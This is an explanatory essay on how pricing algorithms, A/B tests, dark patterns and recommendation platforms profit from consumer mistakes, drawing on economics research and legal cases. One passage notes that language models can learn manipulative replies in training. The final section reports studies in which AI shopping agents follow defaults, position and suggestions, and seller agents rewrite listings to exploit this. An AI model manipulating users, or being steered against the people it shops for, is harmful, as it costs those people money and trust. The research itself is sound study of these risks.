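Calo first proposes modelling what a rational consumer would do and looking for departures from it, but concedes that this probably isn't feasible, because what is rational for one person may not be for another. For example, a young investor can sensibly take risks that an older one shouldn't. Calo then suggests looking for departures from typical behaviour instead, and labelling each one as good or bad for the firm.

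But people will also pay more for candles after a power cut, and they are right to, as Locke's captain was right to buy the anchor. A search for profitable anomalies would find both the candle and jewellery patterns, along with many coincidences. An experiment would rule out only the coincidences, so Calo's method would find some biases mixed in with many other ways of making money.

The idea that markets select practices nobody understands is much older than this debate, and economists have mostly used it to defend markets. In 1950 the economist Armen Alchian argued that economists can predict what firms will do even if firms don't aim at maximum profits or know how to achieve them. Firms try things, copy each other and get lucky, and those that fail to make a profit disappear. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*, Manne and Zywicki (2014) argue that the same process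 favours arrangements that limit the damage done by behavioural biases. For instance, someone who overvalues their home because they own it may benefit from an estate agent who doesn't. A company with several layers of approval may look wasteful but survive because those layers curb its managers' overconfidence.

Most of these examples are mistakes people make as sellers or managers, which are profitable to correct. The harder case for Manne and Zywicki is when the seller profits from the buyer's mistake. Their example is hidden fees, as when a hotel advertises a room for $80 and then charges for parking and internet access. They concede that if sellers could repeatedly fool buyers this way, only the most unscrupulous firms would survive. But they argue that every hotel would then hide its fees, whereas in their experience budget chains such as Motel 6 often included internet access and breakfast,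 while luxury hotels charged extra. They think the luxury hotels were using these fees to charge business travellers more, because their employers pay.

They also cite Southwest, an American airline that at the time advertised free checked bags. According to an article in *Forbes*, the policy cost the airline about $500 million a year in fees but brought in $2 billion in extra revenue. Zywicki reports that most payday loan customers estimate accurately how long they will take to repay, and that those who get it wrong are as likely to guess too long as too short, so their errors don't amount to a bias.

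This is good evidence against the claim that competition always selects for tricks, but it doesn't show that competition usually removes them. Manne and Zywicki say they haven't studied hotels systematically, and hidden fees could survive at some hotels but not others if guests differ in how easily they are fooled. Airline passengers are in an unusually good position to learn, since they pay the bag fee separately and may fly again within months. Someone who bought a coat because of a countdown clock may never find out that the clock was fake. We should expect competition to protect buyers better where mistakes are easy to notice and repeat purchases are common.

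Companies also choose between versions much faster than they gain or lose customers over those choices. A test may last two weeks, while a reputation for hidden fees can take years to affect sales. A design that will eventually drive customers away can therefore easily win the test.

### What happens in real tests

Harry Brignull, a British designer, coined the term "dark patterns" in 2010 for interfaces that work against their users, such as those with hard-to-find cancel buttons or boxes already ticked. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021), Luguri and Strahilevitz define them as interfaces whose designers "knowingly" confuse or manipulate users. That definition would exclude anything that trial and error found without the designers' knowledge. Other researchers call interfaces with unintended side effects "antipatterns", according to *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019), a study of 11,000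 shopping sites.

Luguri and Strahilevitz measured how well dark patterns work. They told a representative sample of American adults that they had been automatically enrolled in an identity theft protection plan, and varied what people had to do to decline it. People who saw mild dark patterns were more than twice as likely to stay enrolled as the control group. Those who saw aggressive ones were almost four times as likely. Less educated participants were significantly more susceptible to the mild version.

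The aggressive version also made people angry, while the mild version caused no comparable backlash. If a company tests only for sign-ups, it will choose the aggressive version. If it also counts complaints and lost customers, it may well settle on the mild one, which customers are less likely to notice or punish. Competition therefore protects people less from mild dark patterns, although these patterns affect fewer of the people who see them.

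Luguri and Strahilevitz presume that dark patterns have spread because companies' secret A/B tests showed that they were profitable. This is plausible, but their experiment can't confirm it. Strahilevitz said in a 2022 presentation to California's privacy regulator that the prevalence of dark patterns implies that they work but doesn't prove it. Companies might also copy each other's designs without testing them.

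Some designs work much better than others. Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2024) asked people to install a browser extension that randomly changed the cookie consent banners they saw. Without any dark patterns, people accepted all cookies more than half the time. Hiding the other options behind an extra click raised acceptance the most, while changes to the banner's appearance had smaller effects. A site that tested these designs to increase consent would probably end up hiding the other options. Some of the extra acceptance may not be a mistake, as with subscriptions that are a chore to cancel.

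The best evidence from a real test is from StubHub, an American ticket resale site. *Price Salience and Product Choice* (Blake, Moshary and colleagues, 2020) analyses an experiment that the company ran on several million visitors in August 2015. Until then, StubHub had shown the full price from the start. During the experiment, half of its American visitors didn't see the fees, about 15% of the ticket price, until checkout. These visitors spent about 21% more and were 14% more likely to buy. StubHub then hid the fees until checkout across the whole site.

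At least 28% of the extra revenue came from people choosing more expensive seats. Someone willing to spend $100 in total would pick a ticket listed at $100 and find at the checkout that it cost $115. To stay within budget, they would have to go back and look for one listed at about $87. Many visitors did go back, often several times, but others paid the higher price.

This experiment is better evidence about buyers' mistakes than the countdown clock, because its two versions differed only in when people learned the full price. Visitors who saw the full price from the start bought roughly what the others would have bought with the same information. The others' extra spending is therefore a reasonable first estimate of the effect of the error, but not of the harm, because they also got better seats. Steve Tadelis, one of the researchers, went further and called the harm to consumers clear in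 *Massive experiment shows why ticket sellers hit you with last-second fees* (2021).

Blake and colleagues found that the effect shrank with experience but persisted after the first purchase, even among experienced users, which suggests that people don't learn quickly from such mistakes. After the switch, sellers on StubHub listed better seats and set round prices more often. They could adapt this way without knowing how buyers perceive fees, because they could see which tickets sold.

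Hiding fees doesn't always increase sales. Blake and colleagues discuss a study of more than 34,000 customers of a German cinema that added a surcharge for 3D films. When the cinema hid the surcharge until the checkout, more people started to buy a ticket but more gave up at the end, and the two effects cancelled out. Choosing the design that sold more tickets would therefore not have favoured hiding the fee. StubHub's history suggests that companies don't always follow their test results either. A 2012 experiment on its site had favoured hiding fees, yet the company moved to upfront fees in January 2014 and kept them for more than a year and a half.

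StubHub's staff may not have had a theory of why hidden fees work, but they knew that they were hiding fees, so it would be hard to call the decision blind. Amazon's Prime subscriptions are a similar case with much more documentation. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American consumer protection agency, sued Amazon for enrolling people in Prime without their consent and making it hard to cancel. The FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2023) quotes a draft memo from late 2020 in which Amazon's designers and researchers described techniques "designed to mislead or trick users". Some employees urged executives to fix the problem.

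The FTC alleged that Amazon executives delayed or reversed clearer designs because those designs would hurt the business. According to the law firm Katten, in *FTC's Landmark $2.5 Billion Amazon Settlement Highlights Ongoing Focus on Dark Patterns*, a lawyer on the FTC's trial team said that Prime sign-ups fell whenever Amazon stopped the practices and that the company then quickly resumed them. This is only the FTC's account, and Katten found the case about cancellation far more convincing than the case about sign-ups. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds without admitting or denying the allegations, according to the law firm Willkie (2025).

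If the FTC's account is right, Amazon did select its pages by results, rejecting the clearer ones because they produced fewer subscribers. But the people running the process had already identified the customers' mistake. Dark patterns on websites are generally a poor place to look for unintended exploitation, because a person usually designs each version and can see what it does. This is less true of chatbots. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) points out that manipulative replies can emerge from training without any designer writing them. Whether such an unplanned effect should count as manipulation is disputed, but it can harm the user just as much as a planned one.

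## How a personalised price comes to include the buyer's mistake

Software that sets a different price for each buyer can profit from mistakes in a way that is much harder to notice than a countdown clock on a web page. Anyone who visits the page can see the clock and ask what it is for, but neither buyer nor seller can tell by looking at a price how much of it is due to a mistake.

Personalised pricing software aims at each person's willingness to pay, the highest price at which they would still buy. Economists usually assume that this depends on how much someone values the product and how much money they have. Bar-Gill (2019), in *Algorithmic Price Discrimination*, argues that it also depends on the person's mistaken beliefs. Suppose two health club customers each value a visit at $20 and will go once a month. One knows this, while the other expects to go every week. A month's membership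 is worth $20 to both, but the optimistic customer would pay about $80 for it.

People can misjudge the price as well as the benefit. In one of Bar-Gill's examples, a credit card costs $50 a year, plus $25 for each late payment. A customer who will pay late twice gets $60 of value from the card but will pay $100 for it. If this customer expects never to pay late, they think the card will cost $50, and take it.

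A company can estimate willingness to pay from its own records. It varies its prices a little, logs who accepts, and trains a model to predict how likely each kind of customer is to accept a given price. It then charges the price at which that probability, multiplied by the profit on a sale, is highest. Suppose a month's gym membership costs the club $10 to provide, and customers with a certain profile accept a price of $30 nine times in ten and a price of $70 six times in ten. The expected profit is $18 at the lower price and $36 at the higher one, so the software charges $70. The calculation is the same whether these customers love exercise or overestimate how often they will go. As Bar-Gill points out, the seller only needs to know their total willingness to pay.

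The software can charge mistaken customers more only if something in their records correlates with the mistake. If optimists and realists look alike in the data, they get the same price. Personalised pricing also works badly when buyers can resell the product to each other, or when they find out what others paid and get angry.

### Transfer and waste

Suppose a monopolist has three possible buyers for a product that costs $20 to make. Ana would get a benefit of $30 from the product, and she knows this. Ben would also get $30 but expects $38. Carla would get only $10 but expects $25.

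If the seller has to charge everyone the same price, the most profitable price is $30. Ana and Ben buy, and the seller makes a profit of $20. A price of $38 would make a profit of $18 from Ben alone, and a price of $25 would make $15 from all three. At $30, Ana and Ben each pay what the product is worth to them, so the buyers' surplus is zero and the total gain is $20. Ben's mistake is harmless here because the seller wants a price that Ana will accept too.

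Now suppose the seller can predict what each of them would pay.

| Buyer | True benefit | Perceived benefit | Personalised price | Seller's profit | Buyer's surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $30 | $30 | $30 | $10 | $0 |
| Ben | $30 | $38 | $38 | $18 | −$8 |
| Carla | $10 | $25 | $25 | $5 | −$15 |
| Total | | | | $33 | −$23 |

The seller makes $13 more than before, the buyers lose $23, and the total gain falls from $20 to $10. Ben's $8 loss is a transfer to the seller, because he pays $8 more for the same product. Of Carla's $15 loss, $5 goes to the seller as profit and $10 is wasted, because the product cost $20 to make and gives her only $10 of benefit.

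Someone who cared only about the total would object to Carla's purchase but not to Ben's price. Both fit the earlier definition of exploiting a bias, because without their mistakes Ben would have paid $30 and Carla would not have bought.

Competition would help Ben more than Carla. If rival sellers pushed the price down to the $20 cost, Ben would gain $10, but Carla would still buy and lose $10.

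A single price doesn't always protect people either. If Ben thought the product was worth $45, the monopolist's best single price would be $45. Ben would lose $15, and Ana, who made no mistake, wouldn't buy it. Personalised pricing would at least let her buy.

### When personalised pricing still helps

The usual argument for personalised pricing is that it lets sellers serve people who can't or won't pay the standard price. Suppose nobody makes mistakes, the product still costs the seller $20, and three buyers value it at $50, $40 and $26. The seller's best single price is $40, which gives the seller $40 of profit and the first buyer a surplus of $10. The third buyer goes without. With perfectly personalised prices, everyone buys and the total gain rises from $50 to $56, but the seller gets all of it.

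Real pricing is less precise than this, so some buyers would benefit. The person who values the product at $26 might be offered it for $23 and gain $3. In an interview for Harvard Magazine's *Controlling AI Influence Over Consumers*, Bar-Gill said it was reasonable to vary prices with people's income or interest in the product, because more people can then buy it.

If the extra buyers misjudge what the product is worth to them, this argument holds only when their mistakes are small enough. If the product is actually worth $22 to the person who values it at $26, a sale at $26 costs that person $4 but still adds $2 to the total. If it is worth less than $20, the sale reduces the total. The buyer gains only if the price is below their willingness to pay by more than their mistake. A seller with rough estimates of willingness to pay may well price that low to avoid losing sales, but more accurate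 predictions would tend to remove this gap.

Other mistakes make people willing to pay too little. Bar-Gill suggests health insurance as an example, because people underestimate their future medical costs. Suppose someone would get $30 of benefit from our $20 product but thinks it is worth $22. They won't buy at a single price of $30. At a personalised price of $22, they buy and gain $8. If they judged the benefit correctly, the seller would charge them $30 and they would gain nothing. Bar-Gill finds that personalised pricing increases the total gain in markets where people mostly underestimate a product. Its effect on buyers as a group is unclear, because those who would have bought anyway pay more.

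The overall harm therefore depends on whether overestimates or underestimates are more common. Bar-Gill expects overestimates to dominate, because sellers gain by encouraging them and by correcting underestimates. This seems plausible, but the argument partly relies on sellers misleading people on purpose, for example through advertising. Bar-Gill also notes that sellers' efforts partly cancel out, because people have limited budgets and a seller who talks up one product draws money away from others.

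A personalised wage can include the worker's mistake in the same way. An employer who sets individual wages wants to know the lowest wage each person would accept, and people can misjudge this too. Suppose a delivery driver's time is worth $12 an hour, and fuel and wear on the car cost another $6. The driver shouldn't work for less than $18, but thinks the car costs only $3 an hour and accepts $15. If the work is worth $25 an hour to the employer, the driver's $3 loss is a transfer to the employer. If it is worth $16, the employer gains $1 and the driver loses $3, a net loss of $2. Bar-Gill's essay only mentions this parallel. *Algorithmic Harm*, his 2025 book with Sunstein, extends the argument to workers, investors and voters.

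### When a bank knows who will overdraw

So far the seller has charged one price up front. Many products also have later fees, and a company that can predict who won't expect them can vary those fees from person to person. *Naïveté-Based Discrimination* (Heidhues and Kőszegi, 2017) analyses this using a simplified model of a bank that charges an account fee plus a fee for each dollar of overdraft.

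Suppose one customer in four overdraws much more than the rest. If the bank can't tell which customers these are, it profits most in the model by charging everyone $4.13 for the account and 50 cents per dollar of overdraft. If it can identify them, what it does depends on why they overdraw.

The customers may simply find overdrafts convenient. In that case the bank gives them free overdrafts and raises their account fee to $11, which they will pay because they know what the account is worth to them. They are worse off than before, but the total gain rises because nobody now avoids a useful overdraft to escape an overdraft fee.

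Customers may instead overdraw by accident, for instance because they mistime their bills. People who don't expect to overdraw won't pay extra for an account that lets them. The bank instead cuts their account fee to $3 and raises their overdraft fee to $2 per dollar. Their account now looks cheaper, but they pay $4 in charges they didn't expect, up from $1. They also give up planned overdrafts that would have been useful, so the total gain falls.

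The bank can use an A/B test to find out which fee to raise, without knowing why these customers overdraw. An outsider who sees a company learn more about its heavy users and respond by raising the fee they didn't expect, rather than the fee they agreed to, can infer that it is probably profiting from a mistake. For overdrafts, the outsider would first have to rule out that heavy users are just riskier to lend to.

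Competition doesn't solve this problem in the model. Banks compete on the account fee, because that is what customers look at, and they pay people to open accounts because they expect overdraft income. Careful customers benefit from those payments. If banks learn to tell careful customers from the others, the careful ones lose this subsidy and the others face the higher overdraft fee. Both groups end up worse off, and the banks still make no profit.

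Heidhues and Kőszegi show that this kind of discrimination never makes everyone better off, but it doesn't always reduce total welfare. Careful mobile phone customers may skip useful calls to avoid going over their allowance. A company that recognises these customers can drop their extra charge without losing money, and they will then call freely. A car dealer who sells useless rustproofing will offer it to everyone, and only naive customers will accept, so identifying them in advance changes nothing. Heidhues and Kőszegi argue that companies probably do discriminate in this way, but concede that direct evidence is limited.

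Sometimes a rival has a reason to correct people's mistakes. In a post about an advertising campaign, Lyft (2026) cites economists who found that its prices and Uber's for the same trips in New York differed by 14% on average. Lyft tells riders that someone who takes 100 rides a year loses $177 by not checking both apps. Lyft gains customers when people correct this mistake. A bank that taught people to avoid overdraft fees would have less to gain, because the customers it won would no longer pay those fees.

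### Credit card offers

The best evidence that companies offer worse terms to people who are more likely to make mistakes comes from credit card offers sent by post. *Do credit card companies screen for behavioural biases?* (Ru and Schoar, 2020) analysed more than 1.3 million of these offers, sent to American households between 1999 and 2016. The study used software to read the letters and recorded each card's terms, where they appeared in the letter and the size of the type.

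With income, credit score, age and several other characteristics held constant, people with graduate degrees received credit card offers with late fees 2% lower, fees for exceeding the credit limit 4% lower and annual fees 11.7% higher than people who had not finished high school. They were also 11% less likely to be offered a low introductory interest rate. So the less educated group tended to get cards that were cheap at first and expensive later. The pattern also held within individual banks. Less educated households were more likely to get an offer that was worse in every respect than another offer from the same bank at the same time.

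Ru and Schoar give two reasons to doubt that the pattern arises because people short of cash reasonably prefer cards that are cheap at first. If customers wanted to pay later, banks would presumably advertise these terms, but more than 90% of the offers mentioned late fees and penalty rates only on the back pages, usually in small type. And at a given level of education, richer people were offered higher late fees, the opposite of what one would expect if these cards were for people short of cash.

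Banks don't exploit customers' mistakes about what a card will cost as fully as they could, because customers who make these mistakes may fail to repay. When American states made unemployment benefits more generous, which reduced this risk, the share of offers with low introductory rates rose by 18.9% and late fees rose by 2.7%. The banks also moved more of the unattractive terms to the back pages. These changes were larger for less educated households.

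The differences in fees are small, since 2% of a $35 late fee is 70 cents. Education is a rough guide to who makes mistakes, and the data cover what banks offered, not what customers paid. Earlier research that Ru and Schoar cite found that customers paid about $14 a month in card fees on average, and that this fell by about 75% over four years as they learned to avoid them. *Behavioral Cross-Selling* (Robinson, Russel and Shi, 2025) provides some newer evidence that missed payments matter to sellers. Store credit cards hold 17% of the balances in its sample but account for 45% of missed minimum payments, which trigger late fees.

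We also can't tell from the offers what the banks intended. Letters to less educated people used simpler language on the front pages and more complex language on the back, and Ru and Schoar think this was deliberate. They may be right, since somebody wrote the letters. But trial and error could produce the same pattern without anyone thinking about education.

### A mistake that everyone makes

A mistake can also enter prices without any personalisation, if nearly everyone makes it. Research on Lyft's fares shows how much of a price left-digit bias could account for, although Lyft's pricing software was not using the bias. List and colleagues, two of whom had been senior economists at Lyft, analysed over 600 million ride requests and found that about half of the fall in demand as fares rise happens when a fare reaches a whole dollar.

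The estimate that Lyft could earn another $160 million a year assumes that passengers notice only half of the cents in a fare. Suppose Lyft lowers every fare that ends in less than 25 cents to the 99-cent price below it, and raises every other fare to the 99-cent price above it. A fare of $14.10 becomes $13.99, and a fare of $14.60 becomes $14.99. If fares are spread evenly across cent endings, a quarter of them go down and the rest go up. The average fare passengers perceive stays the same, so they take about as many rides, but they pay an average of 25 cents more per ride. Over the 650 million rides Lyft provided in 2019, this comes to about $160 million.

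Ignoring the cents isn't obviously a mistake. List and colleagues cite an argument by the economist Kaushik Basu that if every price ended in 99, buyers would learn nothing from the cents and could sensibly ignore them, and sellers rather than buyers would lose out. But the argument doesn't apply to Lyft's fares, which could end in any number of cents.

Personalised fares would probably not add much to what Lyft could earn from this bias. Price sensitivity differed a lot between groups of passengers, and was about three times as high for those who switched between private and shared rides as for those who always chose the same type. But nearly every group, including frequent and occasional users, overlooked close to half of the cents. Individuals may still differ a lot in how much they overlook, but List and colleagues didn't have enough data to measure this. If they don't, software that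 charged each passenger a different fare would mostly respond to how much they cared about the price, not how badly they misread it.

### Caps, disclosure and comparing outcomes

In a 2019 essay, Bar-Gill suggests regulating personalised prices with personalised law, such as capping each buyer's price at what the product is really worth to them. In the example above, the caps would be $30 for Ana, $30 for Ben and $10 for Carla. Ben would pay $30, the seller would refuse to sell to Carla at a loss, and the total gain would return to $20. The buyers' surplus would still be zero, because the caps remove only the effect of the mistake.

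The regulator would have to know everyone's true benefit, and errors would be costly. If the regulator thought the product was worth $18 to Ben, the seller would turn him away and a sale worth $10 would be lost. Bar-Gill suggests that big data may make these estimates possible. This seems too optimistic, because more purchase records would improve estimates of people's total willingness to pay but, as Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies, wouldn't by themselves show which part of it is a mistake.

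The other proposal is personalised disclosure, which would require sellers to tell each buyer what the product is worth to that buyer. Bar-Gill admits that sellers may not have this information and have little reason to acquire it. Disclosure looks more practical when people misjudge their own future behaviour. A gym knows how often similar members turn up, and a bank can predict how much a customer will pay in late fees. But an optimistic gym member may believe the average doesn't apply to them, and sellers have no incentive to write a clear notice.

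More recent proposals rely less on knowing what is good for each individual. Bar-Gill, Sunstein and Talgam-Cohen, in *Algorithmic Harm in Consumer Markets*, recommend making algorithms more transparent and limiting how much worse uninformed or biased customers may do than informed, rational ones. Bar-Gill told Harvard Magazine that evidence that less sophisticated customers pay more should be enough to trigger legal scrutiny, even if nobody knows what data the algorithm uses. Ru and Schoar's comparison by education is close to such a test.

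The 2025 book *Algorithmic Harm*, by Oren Bar-Gill and Cass Sunstein, recommends disclosure, transparency and "policing algorithms" that regulators would use to monitor sellers' prices, according to a review by the think tank CEME. The book divides consumers into sophisticated and unsophisticated. The reviewer objects that a person can be sophisticated about one product and not another, so a regulator would probably need a separate measure of sophistication for each market. In a June 2026 reply to critics, Sunstein and Bar-Gill discuss the drawbacks of forbidding personalisation and why their own proposals might be hard to carry out.

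Comparing outcomes between groups is still more realistic than estimating each person's true benefit. A gap can have an innocent explanation, such as a difference in the cost of serving each group, but a regulator can investigate that. A bias that everyone shares is harder to detect by comparing groups. If Lyft raised its average fare by 25 cents because passengers overlook half of the cents, sophisticated and unsophisticated passengers would pay about the same, so the comparison would show no gap.

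## When better prediction helps buyers and when it steers them to worse products

Besides setting prices, platforms choose which products each customer sees. *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2025) models a platform that learns which products seem better than they are. The platform may steer customers towards those products or away from them, depending mainly on how long the good impression lasts.

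### Products that hide their faults

In the model, every product is either good or bad, and the platform offers a user one product at a time. The user can learn a product's quality only by using it. An ordinary bad product disappoints the user sooner or later, and because good products never do, a single disappointment proves that the product is bad. But some bad products are "glossy", which means that they don't disappoint at first. Acemoglu and colleagues compare them to mobile games that have polished graphics and easy early wins, and earn their money from later in-game purchases.

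Gloss wears off at a rate ρ, so it lasts 1/ρ on average, or two months if ρ is 0.5 per month. Once the gloss is gone, the product behaves like any other bad product.

The user knows that glossy products exist, so a month without problems makes them more confident that the product is good, but not certain. Their confidence grows with each further month without problems. The platform always charges what the user currently expects the product to be worth. If a good product is worth $10 a month and the user thinks there is a 60% chance that this one is good, the price is $6.

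Before AI, the platform knows no more than the user. It offers whichever product the user finds most promising until that product disappoints, then moves on to the next. After AI, the platform can use similar customers' data to work out which products start out glossy. Only bad products are glossy, so it knows these are bad. The user doesn't account for the platform's extra knowledge and so infers nothing from what it offers, which is the only mistake anyone makes in the model.

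The platform now has a reason to avoid a glossy product, because the user will eventually find out and stop buying it. Acemoglu and colleagues call this the helpfulness effect. But the platform also has a reason to offer one, which they call the manipulation effect. While the gloss lasts, the user can't get bad news about the product, so the user's estimate of its quality keeps rising, and so does the price.

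Suppose a user gives each of two products, A and B, a 50% chance of being good and believes that half of all bad products are glossy. The platform knows that A is glossy and B isn't, so A is certainly bad and B has a two-thirds chance of being good. Without gloss, a bad product takes a month on average to disappoint. The platform values each month's revenue only about 60% as much as the previous month's. If the first product it offers disappoints, it switches to the other. The table applies the model's formulas to this case and shows average results per month, with later months weighted in the same way.

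| Average life of the gloss | First offer | Platform's revenue | User's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a month | A (glossy) | $5.96 | −$2.41 |
| Half a month | B | $6.34 | $0.33 |
| Two years | A (glossy) | $6.05 | −$5.71 |
| Two years | B | $6.02 | $0.64 |

Without the data, the platform has no reason to prefer either product. With the data, it starts with B if the gloss lasts half a month, which is better for both the platform and the user. If the gloss lasts two years, it starts with A, which gains the platform three cents a month and costs the user $6.35.

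A more patient platform would behave better. If it valued each month's revenue at 90% of the previous month's, it would start with B even if the gloss lasted two or five years, but not if it lasted ten.

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. However patient the platform is, its data make users better off if gloss fades quickly enough and worse off if it lasts long enough. The platform's profit rises in both cases.

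They also show that when gloss is long-lived, a wider range of products can hurt users. In the example, a quarter of all products are glossy, so a platform with two products has a 44% chance of having at least one glossy product, and a platform with ten has a 94% chance. If the user finds all the products about equally promising, the platform will offer a glossy one whenever it has one. Extra products also give the user more chances of finding a good one, but the harm outweighs this benefit once the range is large enough.

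Acemoglu and colleagues say that their main results hold even if the platform sometimes misjudges which products are glossy. The results depend much more on the user's naivety. A user who understood what the platform knew could treat any unexpected recommendation as a trick and refuse it. The platform then couldn't use its data to manipulate the user, but it also couldn't steer the user away from bad products when gloss is short-lived.

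The platform in this model knows that A is bad and offers it anyway, so the model shows when profit and harm go together but not that harm can arise without intent. A system that learned by trial and error might arrive at the same policy, but only if it tracked revenue over several months. A system that maximised only today's revenue would offer the product the user currently rates highest, so information about gloss wouldn't change its choice. The platform's gain in the example is also only 0.5%, which is too little for a small experiment to detect.

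### Selecting products by the mistakes people make about them

An intermediary can steer people towards bad purchases without knowing anything about quality. *Steering Fallible Consumers* (Heidhues, Köster and Kőszegi, 2023) models a buyer's impression of a product as its true value plus a mistake. The intermediary recommends one product and earns a commission if the buyer buys it.

If the intermediary has good information about true values, its recommendations help buyers. It might recommend the best treatment for an illness that someone has been reading about. But if it has information about people's mistakes instead, it could recommend a credit card with complicated fees to someone whose messages suggest that they don't understand finance. This raises sales without improving what people buy. If the information about mistakes is good enough, nearly everyone buys, including people who would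 have refused a random product. Those people lose on average unless they would have refused too often.

Heidhues and colleagues argue that many A/B tests amount to steering by mistakes. When a company tests two ways of presenting the same product, the product's value stays the same, so any difference in sales must come from how people judge it. They say the same of plausible machine-learning algorithms, which would include systems whose designers never thought about mistakes. But a clearer description may also win sales, by correcting people's underestimate of a product. Heidhues and colleagues argue that real steering is mostly harmful because they think companies encourage people to buy too much, for example by hiding part of the price. They describe their evidence as suggestive.

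They expect steering to do more good when it relies on interests people have declared or searches they started themselves. *Data, Competition, and Digital Platforms* (Bergemann and Bonatti, 2024) models a more favourable case, in which a monopolist platform also tells consumers how well products suit them. The platform matches people with products efficiently, and sellers offer higher quality at lower unit prices there than elsewhere.

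### Buyers who know their own weakness

Warning people about glossy products would help them, at least in principle. *Data Privacy and Algorithmic Inequality* (Liu, Sockin and Xiong, 2023) models buyers who already understand their problem, so a warning would not help them. Some sellers offer ordinary goods, such as music, and others offer "temptation goods", which are bad for whoever buys them. Strong-willed consumers never buy temptation goods, but weak-willed consumers may buy them if they see an advert, and find resisting unpleasant even when they succeed.

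The same data help sellers of both ordinary goods and temptation goods find their customers, and the platform can't promise to share data only with sellers of ordinary goods. Strong-willed people therefore gain from sharing their data, while weak-willed people get better access to goods such as music but also more exposure to temptations such as gambling. Sharing everyone's data always widens the gap between the two groups. If temptation goods are harmful enough, it also reduces total welfare.

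Liu and colleagues show that letting people opt out of data sharing, as European privacy law does, only partly protects them, because people who opt out are safer when many others do too. Suppose that 250 of a platform's 1,000 users are weak-willed, and that each of three temptation goods, including gambling, attracts a third of them. If nobody shares data, a casino that advertises at random reaches someone tempted by gambling about one time in twelve. If the 750 strong-willed users share their data and the others don't, the casino can rule out those who shared and advertise only to those who opted out, one in three of whom is tempted by gambling.

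Liu and colleagues calibrate the model using 2021 figures for online sales and advertising costs, along with evidence on the effects of European privacy law. They find three possible outcomes, because each person's best choice depends on what others do. Total welfare is 16.6% higher when everyone shares data than when the fewest people do, but the gap between strong-willed and weak-willed users is 11.3% wider. These percentages depend heavily on the model's assumptions. The calibration also leaves out people who don't realise they are weak-willed and so wouldn't think of opting out.

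As in the glossiness model, the sellers know what they are doing. The two models differ in who gets hurt, since glossy products can fool anyone and temptation goods harm only some users. In a later version, Liu and colleagues describe the harm as predatory lending, where a bad decision can cost far more than buying a disappointing game.

### When markets correct the problem

In some markets, a platform that sells bad products eventually loses customers, because they learn, warn each other and switch to rivals. The risk of losing them also gives the platform a reason to treat them well in the first place. But both effects depend on conditions that often don't hold.

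People can learn from mistakes that they notice and soon have a chance to repeat, such as paying credit card fees. They have much less chance to learn from forgotten subscriptions. In an earlier version of their study, Einav and colleagues found that people who had taken cash advances, which they treated as a sign of low financial sophistication, were less attentive to their subscriptions. The customers who most need to learn may therefore learn most slowly.

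Subscriptions also show that a company's interest in long-term retention isn't always enough to protect customers. A customer who has forgotten about a subscription still counts as retained, so a company that maximises retention has a reason not to remind them. In the glossiness example, patience made the platform behave better only because the user would eventually discover the product's true quality. If the user never discovered it, even a very patient platform would start with the glossy product.

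Reputation has a similar limit, because people who review a glossy product in its first month will praise it. Acemoglu and colleagues add that even users who reason perfectly learn less from reviews than the platform does, because they see only a summary of past scores. Reviews should work much better for restaurants than for pensions, because diners can tell by the end of the evening if a meal was bad.

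The glossiness model has only one platform, and the Brookings Institution's summary of it, *A model of behavioral manipulation*, says it is unclear whether several competing platforms would manipulate less. Teh and Wright (2022) model competition among sellers, with an intermediary that considers both prices and commissions when it recommends them. In this model, sellers offer higher commissions to get recommended and charge higher prices, and prices rise as more sellers compete.

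Competition between advisers may not lead them to point out buyers' mistakes. *Deception under Competitive Intermediation* models a market in which several intermediaries could educate buyers about a product's hidden costs. If buyers' misunderstanding is large, there is an equilibrium in which none of the intermediaries does so and all earn high commissions, presumably because sellers have to pay them not to warn buyers. Buyers ultimately pay for these commissions, so they end up worse off than if the intermediaries had been unable to educate them. No such equilibrium exists if the misunderstanding is small.

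The same problem affects comparison sites that earn commissions. In Teh and Wright's model, consumers benefit from the intermediary only if searching for themselves would be difficult enough. A comparison tool is more trustworthy if buyers pay for it, or if it comes from a rival who gains when they switch, as with Lyft's campaign to get riders to check both apps.

### AI shopping agents

Software that shops on a person's behalf could avoid many human mistakes. It can read the back pages of a credit card offer and cancel a free trial on time. But it may have biases of its own.

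*AI agents are sensitive to nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2026) tested 14 language models on a game that psychologists had already used with people. The player chooses between baskets of prizes whose values are mostly hidden, and can spend points to reveal some of the values before choosing. In some rounds the game offered one basket as a default. People chose this basket 51% of the time when it wasn't the default and 88% of the time when it was. Four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, accepted the default every time.

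Accepting the default was usually a good idea in this game, so these models scored well. Suggestions are a better test of judgement, because the game picked the suggested basket at random. People accepted 35% of suggestions made at the start of a round, and eight of the models accepted significantly more. Most models also scored lower than people in these rounds.

The strongest reasoning models, such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, were about as easy to influence as people. That is an improvement, but it offers little protection to people who want an agent because they are easily influenced themselves. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 accepted 99% of defaults. Low reasoning effort cost nearly 30 times as much as minimal, and medium effort over 100 times as much, so companies that offer cheap or free agents will have a reason to limit reasoning. Newer models may do better, and Cherep and colleagues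 warn that a stylised game can't show how large the effects are in practice. But they cite a companion study, *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), as evidence that the effects can be large on realistic websites.

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes et al., 2025) tested AI agents in a mock online shop with eight products arranged in two rows. All three models in the main experiment favoured the top row. Claude Sonnet 4 was about 3.4 times as likely to choose a product when it was in the top row as when it was directly below. Telling agents to ignore position made no significant difference. The agents resisted some sales techniques and were less likely to choose products labelled as sponsored. But when one of several otherwise identical products was slightly cheaper, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 9% of the time.

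Sellers can learn to exploit these quirks. Allouah and colleagues gave another AI agent data on competitors' sales and asked it to rewrite a product's description. A single rewrite significantly increased the product's market share in a quarter of the experiments, and the average gain was between 2.5 and 6 percentage points, depending on the shopping agent. The seller's agent needed only sales figures to find these rewrites, though some of them may simply have given buyers more useful information.

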